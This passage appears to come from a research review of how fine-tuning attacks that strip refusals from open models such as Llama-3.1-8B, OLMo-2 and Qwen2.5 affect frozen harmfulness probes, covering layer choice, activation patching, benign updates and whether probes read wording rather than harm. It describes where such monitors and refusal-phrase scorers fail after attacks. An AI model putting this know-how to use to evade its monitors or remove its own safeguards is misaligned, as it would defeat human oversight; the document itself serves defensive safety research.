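In OLMo-2-7B, the probe's accuracy falls steadily with depth. With the new threshold set so that 95 of the 100 benign prompts are not flagged, the probe catches about 97% of harmful prompts at layer 9 but only about half at layer 24. Accuracy falls less in Llama. In Qwen, it is lowest at layer 28 and higher again at layer 36. At layer 28, accuracy also varies widely among Qwen's three attacked models.

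Before the attack, probes detected harmfulness roughly as well or better in the deeper layers than in earlier ones. In the original OLMo-2-7B, AUROC on held-out prompts rose from 0.946 at layer 9 to 0.976 at layers 19 and 24. In the original Llama, it varied little with depth. After the attack, the probe directions learned on the original model probably fit the deeper layers' activations less well. The information itself probably remains there, since retrained probes worked well in the late layers of the Llama model that Tian and colleagues attacked.

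The structure of the residual stream suggests why. Let uₖ be the vector that layer k adds for a given token in the original model, and uₖ′ the vector it adds after the attack. Lee and colleagues' attack leaves the initial token vectors alone, so after l layers the activation has moved by

δ = (u₁′ − u₁) + (u₂′ − u₂) + … + (uₗ′ − uₗ).

The input to a deeper probe is a sum that includes the outputs of more layers altered by fine-tuning, and each altered layer also changes the input to the layers above it. These changes can partly cancel, which may be why Qwen's probe does better at layer 36 than at layer 28.

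An operator who picked the layer with the best AUROC on the original OLMo-2-7B would choose layer 19 or 24, where the probe did worst after the attack. Layer 9 had an AUROC 0.03 lower before the attack but kept far more accuracy afterwards. Results on the original model often don't clearly favor one layer anyway. When Tsatsos chose the layer separately for each of eight splits of XSTest, the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B.

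Probing shallow layers does not always solve the problem. Duan tested frozen probes at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after routine updates. LoRA updates degraded the probes at most of these depths. The damage was greatest in the middle layers after quantised LoRA (QLoRA), which trains the added matrices on top of a model whose weights are stored in four bits each. Storing the weights at lower precision without further training had almost no effect at any depth.

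These layer results combine four kinds of probe, and only one of them detects harmful requests. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also uneven, because Duan used LoRA to train for instruction following, refusal behaviour and privacy, but QLoRA only for refusal behaviour. The weak middle layers could therefore be partly due to the training data.

### Patching in the original model's state

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state during a run to find out what that part causes. Lee and colleagues patched one layer at a time:

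1. The original model and the compromised model read the same harmful prompt.
2. At the chosen layer, the researchers overwrite the compromised model's residual stream with the original model's, at every token of the prompt.
3. The compromised model's remaining layers process these vectors and choose the next token.
4. Both models receive that token, and the researchers overwrite the state at its position too. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the answer ends.

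Because the layers above the patch receive only the patched state, patching at layer l is equivalent to running a network with the original weights up to and including layer l and the compromised weights above it. Patching at the last layer gives the original model's refusal rate.

In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusals on only 0–5% of AdvBench requests. Patching at layer 15 restored them on 77–91%, and patching at layer 18 on 90–93%, close to the original model's rate.

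Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where the refusal rate reaches half the rate measured with the last layer patched. The table gives this depth as a fraction of the network's depth, averaged over the successful attacks at each dose.

| Checkpoint | Smallest dose with a successful attack | Transition depth at that dose | Transition depth at dose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
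| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

After a larger attack, more of the lower network must be original before the model refuses again. This held for all six checkpoints, which come from only four families. The average did not change between doses of 50 and 100 in any checkpoint. Lee and colleagues measured eight layers per model, three to five layers apart, so they could have missed small changes.

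The transition may look sharper than the internal change because the models always chose the most probable next token. A refusal therefore appears as soon as its opening word becomes the most probable, so the refusal rate could jump suddenly even if that word's probability rose gradually from layer to layer.

Lee and colleagues also patched Llama with the original model's state from a different prompt, and found that not just any patched-in state would disrupt the harmful answer and produce a refusal. At layer 18, the state from the same prompt restored refusals on 90–95% of requests, the state from another harmful prompt on 47–55%, and the state from a benign prompt on 0–7%. At layer 27, the state from another harmful prompt worked as well as the state from the same prompt, while the state from a benign prompt restored no refusals. The state at this layer, close to the output, may encode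 a refusal that fits almost any request.

### What the transition depth means

The compromised model's upper layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the original model's state. The attack changed those layers too, but Llama still produced most refusals despite the changes above layer 15, as long as the layers below were intact.

Lee and colleagues patched the original model's layer 12 state into the fine-tuned Llama. A frozen probe at that layer would have worked as well as it did on the original model, yet the fine-tuned model still complied with nearly every request. An intact harmfulness signal at layer 12 is therefore not enough for refusal if the layers above it are compromised.

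When Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 examples, refusals still disappeared. The transition therefore does not show that refusal is stored at that depth. It shows where one particular attack removed refusal, and another attack can remove it elsewhere in the network.

Experiments on unattacked models also suggest that refusal can be lost at more than one location. Lee and colleagues found that the last layers to write the refusal direction into the residual stream were above the transition depth in two checkpoints and below it in two others. Removing the direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusals. Tian and colleagues also disrupted refusal near the output by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at layer 27 of 28, which raised its attack success rate on 30 requests from about 10% to 63%.

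Patching replaces the whole state, so it does not identify which part refusal depends on. Lee and colleagues therefore took the differences between the original and compromised states over a set of prompts, found the single direction that accounted for most of them, and restored only the component along that direction. In OLMo-2-13B at layer 22, this worked as well as restoring the whole state, and the model refused every request. In Llama at layer 22, refusal evidently depended on both parts together, since restoring the whole state brought back refusals on 93% of requests, restoring only the component on none, and restoring everything except that component on 10%.

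Adding the original refusal direction back was a less demanding repair, but it worked poorly. The best setting raised Llama's refusal rate only to 37%. One setting restored Qwen2.5-14B's refusal rate to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly benign prompts.

### Where the weights changed

The size of the weight changes at each layer does not reveal the transition depth either. Let ΔWₗ be the change to the weights in layer l. Lee and colleagues calculated the depth d below which three-quarters of the total squared change lies:

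Σₗ≤d |ΔWₗ|² = 0.75 Σₗ |ΔWₗ|².

Between doses of 50 and 100, this depth increased in all four checkpoints where it was measured, while the average transition depth stayed the same. The size of a change to a weight matrix may not indicate how much it affects refusal.

An attack can remove most refusals by fine-tuning only a few layers at either the bottom or the top of the network. Training only the bottom four layers on 100 harmful examples reduced refusal rates to between 0% and 32% across the six checkpoints. Training only the top four layers removed most refusals in five of them, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57–69% of requests. Models that stopped refusing did not always give harmful answers. When only the top four layers were trained, Llama Guard labelled 70–75% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, but no more than 28% of those from Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B or Qwen2.5-14B.

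The attack on Llama's top four layers changed only layers 28 to 31, so for any prompt, the activations below them are identical to the original model's. A frozen probe at layer 24 therefore gives every prompt the same score as before, and its old threshold still works as before. Yet the attacked model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, so refusal can disappear while the harmfulness signal at a lower layer is unchanged.

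A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself could keep a probe valid by freezing every layer up to the one the probe reads. This may interfere only slightly with ordinary training. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on a mixture of 95 benign and five harmful examples with layers 0 to 17 frozen. Its average loss on new benign answers fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 when they trained all the layers. Freezing would protect the probe's readings of a prompt, but it would not guarantee that the model still refused.

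### From the first words to the whole answer

The effect of an attack is also visible at the output, in the probability that an answer will open with a refusal. Tian and colleagues compiled 22 refusal openings and added up their probabilities:

P(refusal opening) = Σⱼ Πₜ p(yⱼₜ | prompt, yⱼ₁, …, yⱼ,ₜ₋₁),

where yⱼₜ is token t of opening j. They measured this on 48 harmful cybersecurity requests. In five models, the average was 0.52 to 0.92 before fine-tuning on 300 general harmful examples and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. The measure misses refusals worded in other ways, but a drop this large shows that the attack had changed the answer before the model wrote its first word.

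Tian and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the original and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B differ. The logit lens converts the residual stream at earlier layers into word probabilities, using the conversion the model normally applies after its last layer. In their example, "cannot" becomes a leading prediction in the original model around layers 18 and 19, while "Sure" appears in the fine-tuned model around layer 20. These layers are slightly above the transition depth that Lee and colleagues found in the same model. The agreement is only suggestive, because the attacks differed, the example is a single request, and intermediate vectors do not always correspond clearly to words.

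A different fine-tune mostly preserved the refusals at the start of answers. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples from CyberStrike, a cybersecurity dataset, then grouped 110 HarmBench requests by how likely the model was to open its answer with a refusal.

| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Answers that began as refusals but turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
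| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

All 110 requests had at least a 0.3 probability of a refusal opening, but 83 of the answers went on to give harmful content. The general harmful examples had cut the same model's refusal-opening probability from 0.86 to 0.05 on the cybersecurity requests. One attack can thus make a model harmful by removing the refusal at the start, while another lets the model begin to refuse and then give a harmful answer.

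A scorer that checks only for refusal phrases would count many of the CyberStrike answers as safe. Such answers made up less than 1% of responses in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Tian and colleagues tested one model with this dataset, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

In their patching experiment, Lee and colleagues supplied the original model's state at every new token, which supported the whole refusal and not just its opening. The experiment does not test whether restoring the state at the prompt alone would be enough to recover refusal.

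Tian and colleagues' training experiments suggest that protecting only the first token of a refusal often isn't enough to prevent harmful answers. They repeated the harmful fine-tuning on five models while also training them to preserve refusals on eight fixed harmful prompts. Without this protection, the average attack success rate was 95.1%. Preserving the original probabilities for the first token and training the model to produce the first token of a refusal reduced the rate to 61.7%. Training on the complete refusal instead reduced it to 23.1%.

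## Frozen probes after benign fine-tuning and routine updates

Developers also change models for ordinary reasons, such as making them cheaper to run, adapting them to a task or training them to refuse more. Several researchers have tested frozen probes after such updates. Most measured only the probe's performance, so their results show how well it works after weight changes in general and are only indirect evidence about models that have lost their refusals.

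### Twelve updates to two models

Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources. Three used LoRA at rank 16 to train the model to follow instructions, to refuse unsafe requests or to remove personal information from text. Another three merged these LoRA matrices into the original weights, and one used QLoRA to train the model to refuse unsafe requests.

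The benchmark has four kinds of probe:

- The harmfulness probe predicts the harm labels of prompts in WildGuardMix, a public moderation dataset.
- The XSTest probe separates that benchmark's unsafe prompts from its safe but alarming ones.
- The privacy probe detects personal information in a text.
- The high-stakes probe separates synthetic prompts about serious situations from matched prompts about trivial ones.

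The XSTest probe, which Duan calls a "refusal-compliance" monitor, is in effect a second harmfulness probe, because its labels describe the prompts rather than the model's answers.

All the probes are logistic and read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers. For each layer, Duan trained five versions on different subsets of the training prompts. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations of model, probe, update, layer and subset. The rest are missing because Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantisation methods. Duan compared each probe's AUROC before and after the update on the same held-out prompts, which avoids the inflation in Lee and colleagues' main figures.

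| Update | Measurements | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
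| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation hardly affected the probes, while fine-tuning often damaged them. Duan suggests that this is because quantisation methods, unlike fine-tuning, are designed to preserve a model's outputs, and tend to preserve its activations as well.

The number of measurements overstates the amount of independent evidence. Merging LoRA matrices into the weights leaves the model's computation almost unchanged, so testing the merged versions mainly checks the software. The fine-tuning results come mainly from four training runs on each of two models. When Duan repeated the safety training with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024.

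### The harmfulness probe

Results also differed between probes. The table pools all twelve updates.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | Share losing at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
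| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |

The pooled figures understate how often the harmfulness probe degraded after fine-tuning, because a third of the measurements come from quantisation. Of the 630 harmfulness measurements, 226 showed a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC. Quantisation caused only 16 losses of that size across all four probes, so between 210 and 226 of the 420 harmfulness measurements after fine-tuning (50% to 54%) must have shown one.

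The 10-point drop in detection means the probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably, since the threshold is reset for each model. An operator who kept the old threshold could see a larger or smaller change. The 10-point figure is noisy because the test used only about 150 harmless prompts, but the median loss was still 8.7 points at a 5% false-positive rate.

The harmfulness probe deteriorated mainly after safety training; its AUROC fell by only 0.017 after privacy training. Duan did not measure refusals, and none of the updates trained a model to comply with harmful requests. The instruction-following update most resembles the benign fine-tuning that can weaken refusals, but the tables pool its results with those of the other updates.

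Retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 measurements, pooled over the kinds of probe. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the signal without erasing it. Realignment also succeeded, which supports the same conclusion because a linear map cannot restore information that the activations no longer contain.

Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model, using features such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original scores. For a family of updates left out of the predictor's training, the predicted and actual changes in AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a table of past averages. For a model left out of training, the correlations were 0.67 for the predictor and 0.64 for the table. Such predictions can help an operator decide which probes to recheck first, but the probes still need to be rechecked.

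### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos tested a larger change. He trained logistic probes on four base models and applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest. He sorted its prompts into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorizing how a particular alarming word had appeared in training. This may be one reason his AUROCs are lower than Duan's on the same benchmark.

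The table shows the frozen probe's AUROC on each successor, with the result for a probe retrained on that successor in brackets. The rotation is the angle between the base model's harmfulness direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | AUROC, distilled | Rotation, distilled | AUROC, instruction-tuned | Rotation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (0.881) | 34.9° | 0.872 (0.899) | 33.6° |
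| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (0.930) | 35.1° | 0.925 (0.948) | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (0.923) | 31.2° | 0.926 (0.951) | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (0.958) | 30.5° | 0.938 (0.948) | 17.1° |

The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, which was not used to train the probes, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. With only 450 XSTest prompts, Tsatsos cannot rule out small losses, and he describes the results as similar accuracy rather than proven equivalence.

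The frozen probe's AUROC stayed stable because two effects roughly cancelled out. Retrained probes did better on every successor than the original probe had done on the base model, so the successors' activations separate the classes more clearly. However, the frozen probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 below the retrained one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) supports the first effect, reporting that post-training lowered the error of truth probes on Olmo 3 at every number of training labels. But *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports 20% worse separation between classes in instruction-tuned models than in base models, so this gain is not guaranteed.

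The old threshold was less reliable than the probes' ranking of prompts. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Shire and Kim found the same kind of error after many public updates.

Tsatsos did not measure behaviour either. Chat models usually refuse much more than their base models. Latif and colleagues found that Olmo 3's finished reasoning version was also much safer than its base model, giving unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests. However, a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning on maths gave more unsafe answers than the base model on another benchmark (39.2% compared with 35.4%). The type of successor is therefore not enough to tell whether it refuses more than its base model.

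### Why a rotation can cost so little

A frozen probe can keep most of its accuracy after a rotation of 35° because the angle alone does not determine how much the scores overlap. Suppose the harmful and harmless activations in the successor form two round normal clouds, each with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart. If the frozen probe's direction is at an angle θ to the line between the centres, then along that direction the centres are D cos θ apart and the standard deviation is still σ. The class separation, which is the distance between the centres divided by the standard deviation, therefore falls from D/σ to (D cos θ)/σ.

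At 30°, the probe keeps 87% of the separation. Even this loss looks small in AUROC, which equals Φ(d/√2) for a separation of d. If the successor's own probe had an AUROC of 0.93, the frozen probe's would be about 0.90.

Real clouds are not round. Let v be the direction between the centres, u the perpendicular direction into which the frozen probe has turned, and σᵥ and σᵤ the standard deviations along them. If the variation along u is unrelated to the variation along v, the share of separation that the probe keeps is

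1/√(1 + (σᵤ/σᵥ)² tan²θ).

With equal standard deviations, this reduces to cos θ, so at 35° the probe keeps 82%. It keeps 94% if the activations vary half as much along u as along v, and 58% if they vary twice as much. At 73°, the angle that Llorente-Saguer measured in Gemma-3, the probe would keep only 52% even if the activations varied half as much along u as along v.

In the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that cos θ predicts. Part of the rotation may have been toward directions along which prompts vary little. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four models, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference from cos θ. Tsatsos also measured the angle between mean-difference directions, but his frozen probes were logistic and could have pointed in different directions.

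Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction about as far as it rotated 38 other directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Rotation by itself is therefore not evidence that training has specifically changed how a model represents harm.

Duan's XSTest probe looks much more stable than the harmfulness probe mainly because AUROC near its maximum changes little even when the separation does. By the formula for AUROC, the harmfulness probe's median fall from 0.946 to 0.922, taken at face value, is a loss of about 12% of the separation, and the XSTest probe's fall from 0.993 to 0.988 is a loss of about 8%.

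*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports a much worse result, with classifiers falling from 85% AUROC to 50%, which is chance, after simulated perturbations that moved each embedding by about 1°. Tsatsos's preliminary experiments suggest that real training does not act like this simulation. Models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations within about 1.1° of the base model's on average, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Distillation moved the activations by 16° to 38° on average, again with little effect on AUROC.

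### Training that adds refusals

Bakker and Louizos found larger losses after training two Qwen2.5 models (3B and 7B parameters) to refuse harmful requests. They trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 refusal examples based on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts. They compared ordinary probes with their anchored probes, which use the angles between a prompt's activation and those of reference prompts.

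The table gives the average drop in AUROC. Each range covers two quantisation methods or, for refusal training, LoRA and QLoRA at both training set sizes.

| Model | Ordinary probe, quantisation only | Ordinary probe, refusal training | Anchored probe, refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.023–0.036 | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002–0.003 | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 |

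Training on more examples did not consistently do more damage. With LoRA, the ordinary probe on the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.081 after 256 examples and 0.051 after 512.

These losses are much larger than Duan's median of 0.005 for the XSTest probe, although both studies used Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the difference may come from how the studies summarise results across layers. Bakker and Louizos average over six layers, so one badly damaged layer can lower the result considerably but may hardly affect a median. The training data also differed, and Duan's median includes updates unrelated to refusals. The XSTest probe's stability in Duan's benchmark therefore does not guarantee stability after other safety training.

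The anchored probes had their advantage when they used reference-prompt activations saved from the original model. Recomputing those activations with the updated model gave mixed results. For the smaller model with 512 examples, it increased the loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06. Recomputing reference activations after an update to the same model therefore may not help.

Bakker and Louizos report no refusal rates for this experiment. Since the training taught the models to refuse, the experiment tests strengthened safety training rather than lost refusals. It still shows that even harmless fine-tuning can damage a frozen harmfulness probe.

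### Benign training that weakens refusals

Whether benign fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the model, the data and the length of training. Orgad and colleagues trained three chat models for one pass over Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the harmfulness of the models' answers to unsafe requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. These scores were substantially higher than before fine-tuning but well short of full compliance. The experiment did not use probes.

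Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the increase in harmful answers after benign fine-tuning can fade with further training. They fine-tuned four chat models on five benign datasets and, after each of five passes through the training data, tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B was safer on average. Only Llama-3.2-1B had become more harmful on average.

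Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often answered unsafe requests with a single letter or word, and the classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Before testing a probe on a model that is supposed to have lost its refusals, a researcher therefore has to read some of its answers to confirm the loss rather than assume it from the training data.

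*DataShield* comes closest to measuring both behaviour and activations. After benign fine-tuning, its models gave harmful answers to many requests from DirectHarm4, a set of harmful prompts. These prompts' last-token activations scored higher than before on measures of both compliance and perceived harmfulness. If the harmfulness measure used the original model's direction, a fixed threshold along that direction would still catch these prompts. It might also flag more harmless prompts, because their scores could have risen too.

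*DataShield* relies on a low-dimensional plot to show that the classes separate, and the plot gives no error rate for a frozen probe. No published study appears to report a frozen probe's AUROC on a model that has measurably lost refusals through benign fine-tuning.

Suitable models would be easy to make. One could train a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeat Guo and colleagues' LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and report both the fine-tuned model's refusals and the frozen probe's AUROC.

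The blog post *harmfulness directions in olmo* provides harmfulness directions and class averages for 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. These would help trace how the direction rotates during training, but studying lost refusals would still require fine-tuning the finished model further.

### How benign and harmful fine-tuning compare

Lee and colleagues' stricter test is the closest comparison to Duan's harmfulness probe. Both studies used logistic probes on the last token of the prompt, fine-tuned with rank-16 LoRA, and tested on prompts outside the probe's training set. In Lee and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC fell by roughly 0.02 to 0.15 after harmful fine-tuning, though some of that drop may be due to harder test prompts. In Duan's models, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about half of the measurements after fine-tuning. The AUROC of Bakker and Louizos' ordinary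 probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average.

These ranges overlap, so they give no clear evidence that harmful fine-tuning damages a probe's ranking more than safety training does. They also can't show that the damage is equal, because the studies tested different fine-tuned models, with different prompts and amounts of training.

In Lee and colleagues' study, recalibrating the threshold helped after harmful fine-tuning but not in the benign control, where the original threshold evidently still worked better. Shire and Kim's results show that the original threshold does not always work better after benign updates.

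Harmful fine-tuning may rotate the harmfulness direction more than routine updates do. Tian and colleagues measured a rotation of 69° in Llama-3.1-8B, while Tsatsos found 24° and 35° between the base version of that model and its two successors. The two studies used different prompts and took activations from different tokens, and Tsatsos rescaled the activations before measuring the angle, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

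## What the probe reads: harm, wording or pretrained knowledge

If a probe still works after fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts still produce different activations. This does not prove that the model still recognises harm, because the probe may be detecting differences in the prompts' wording, which fine-tuning cannot change. This difference in activations may also come mostly from pretraining rather than safety training, and the model may not use it at all.

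### Separating prompts by their words

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to TF-IDF values, which weight each word by how often it appears in a prompt and how rare it is across prompts. This classifier separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe's score of 0.99 on the same two datasets is not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

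On the more closely matched prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the word classifier scored only 0.834 to 0.846, and the frozen probes beat it in 67 of 72 measurements. That comparison favours the probes, because Lee and colleagues cross-validated the word classifier but tested the probes on the same prompts used to train them. In a stricter test on new prompts, the frozen probes still beat the word classifier in all 12 measurements, by margins ranging from a negligible 0.011 to 0.129.

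A probe can clearly outperform a word classifier and still respond only to dangerous vocabulary. A word classifier trained on 400 prompts can't use words that are missing from them. But a language model represents related words by similar vectors, so a probe that has learned to respond to "bomb" will probably respond to "grenade" too, even if "grenade" isn't in the training prompts.

### Failures on new datasets

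Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn phrasing and trigger words. They trained support vector machines, which are classifiers similar to logistic probes, on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. These probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Word-based classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate.

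The probes did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained the probes with Alpaca as the harmless class and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. The table shows how many prompts from three other datasets these probes flagged in some of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
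|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so a shift in scores between datasets could explain some of the missed prompts, but not all of them. If the probes ranked prompts well and only the threshold were wrong, they would still flag a larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones. But nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

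Sentence form is a likely reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could do well by classifying every instruction as harmless, but it would then miss nearly all of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their experiments shows how much form can matter.

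In one test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

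These errors come partly from the training data. Every training prompt with AdvBench's phrasing was harmful, so nothing taught the probe to ignore it. A probe trained on both original and cleaned prompts might find a better direction in the same activations. The experiment also does not show whether the original prompts scored higher than their cleaned versions, since both could score above the threshold.

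Changing the layer or the classifier did not help. Probes on the first layer's output, where the model has done little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on the training datasets but flagged only 23% to 33% of AdvBench. A small neural network trained in place of the linear classifier also failed on the cleaned prompts.

Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. But the harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets are easy to tell apart by their words, so the cleaned prompts would have been a better test of understanding.

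The choice of token may also have lowered the probes' scores. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) compared ways of reading activations in 28 combinations of model and training data. In every combination, probes on the last token did worse than probes on pooled activations. Their AUROC was on average 20.5 percentage points lower than that of probes using max pooling.

The same study concludes that its probes detect harmfulness rather than formatting, because probes trained on dataset samples inserted into templates did nearly as well as probes trained on real model messages. This makes message format an unlikely explanation, but the inserted samples keep their vocabulary, so the probes could still be responding to the words rather than the harm.

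### Prompts that share their alarming words

XSTest is a better test of whether probes rely on vocabulary, because its safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. Of the four text-only classifiers Tsatsos tried on it, the best used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728. The classifier based on single words had 0.679, and the one based on prompt length had 0.508. The probes on his four base models beat the best text classifier on every held-out group of prompts, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 depending on the model, which suggests that they detect more than keywords.

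The probes' advantage was less consistent on OR-Bench. The text classifier trained on XSTest scored 0.640 there, and the probes beat it by 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlap, and by 0.20 in Qwen2.5-32B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

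Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some false alarms may be errors in the labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process. But the low false-alarm rate on Alpaca shows that the false alarms are concentrated on prompts that sound dangerous.

His results also support the idea that threshold shifts contributed to the failures Wang and colleagues found. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

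### Probing an untrained network

Testing a probe before the model has learned anything can also show how much the probe depends on wording. Researchers tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. At each checkpoint, they tested a mean-difference probe on new prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC was already very high near the start of training.

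A network with random weights can produce this result because it still gives each token its own vector. Attention in such a network roughly averages the vectors of earlier tokens. If a prompt has n tokens t₁, …, tₙ with vectors e(t₁), …, e(tₙ), and the layers above act approximately as a fixed matrix A, then

w·x ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ w·A e(tᵢ).

Each token contributes a fixed amount to the score, whatever the sentence means. The probe is in effect a word-count classifier.

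The researchers then had a language model reword the test prompts. At early checkpoints, the AUROC for some types of harm fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewording must have left some superficial cue.

The researchers also tested the directions on Wang and colleagues' data, comparing the original harmful prompts with their cleaned versions. The untrained network now scored close to chance, and AUROC tended to rise during training. The directions from later in training therefore respond to more than sentence form, even though the researchers computed them from ordinary, unmatched datasets. When the harmless prompts were also reworded, AUROC was again high early in training, which shows that a difference in style between the classes can easily inflate the score.

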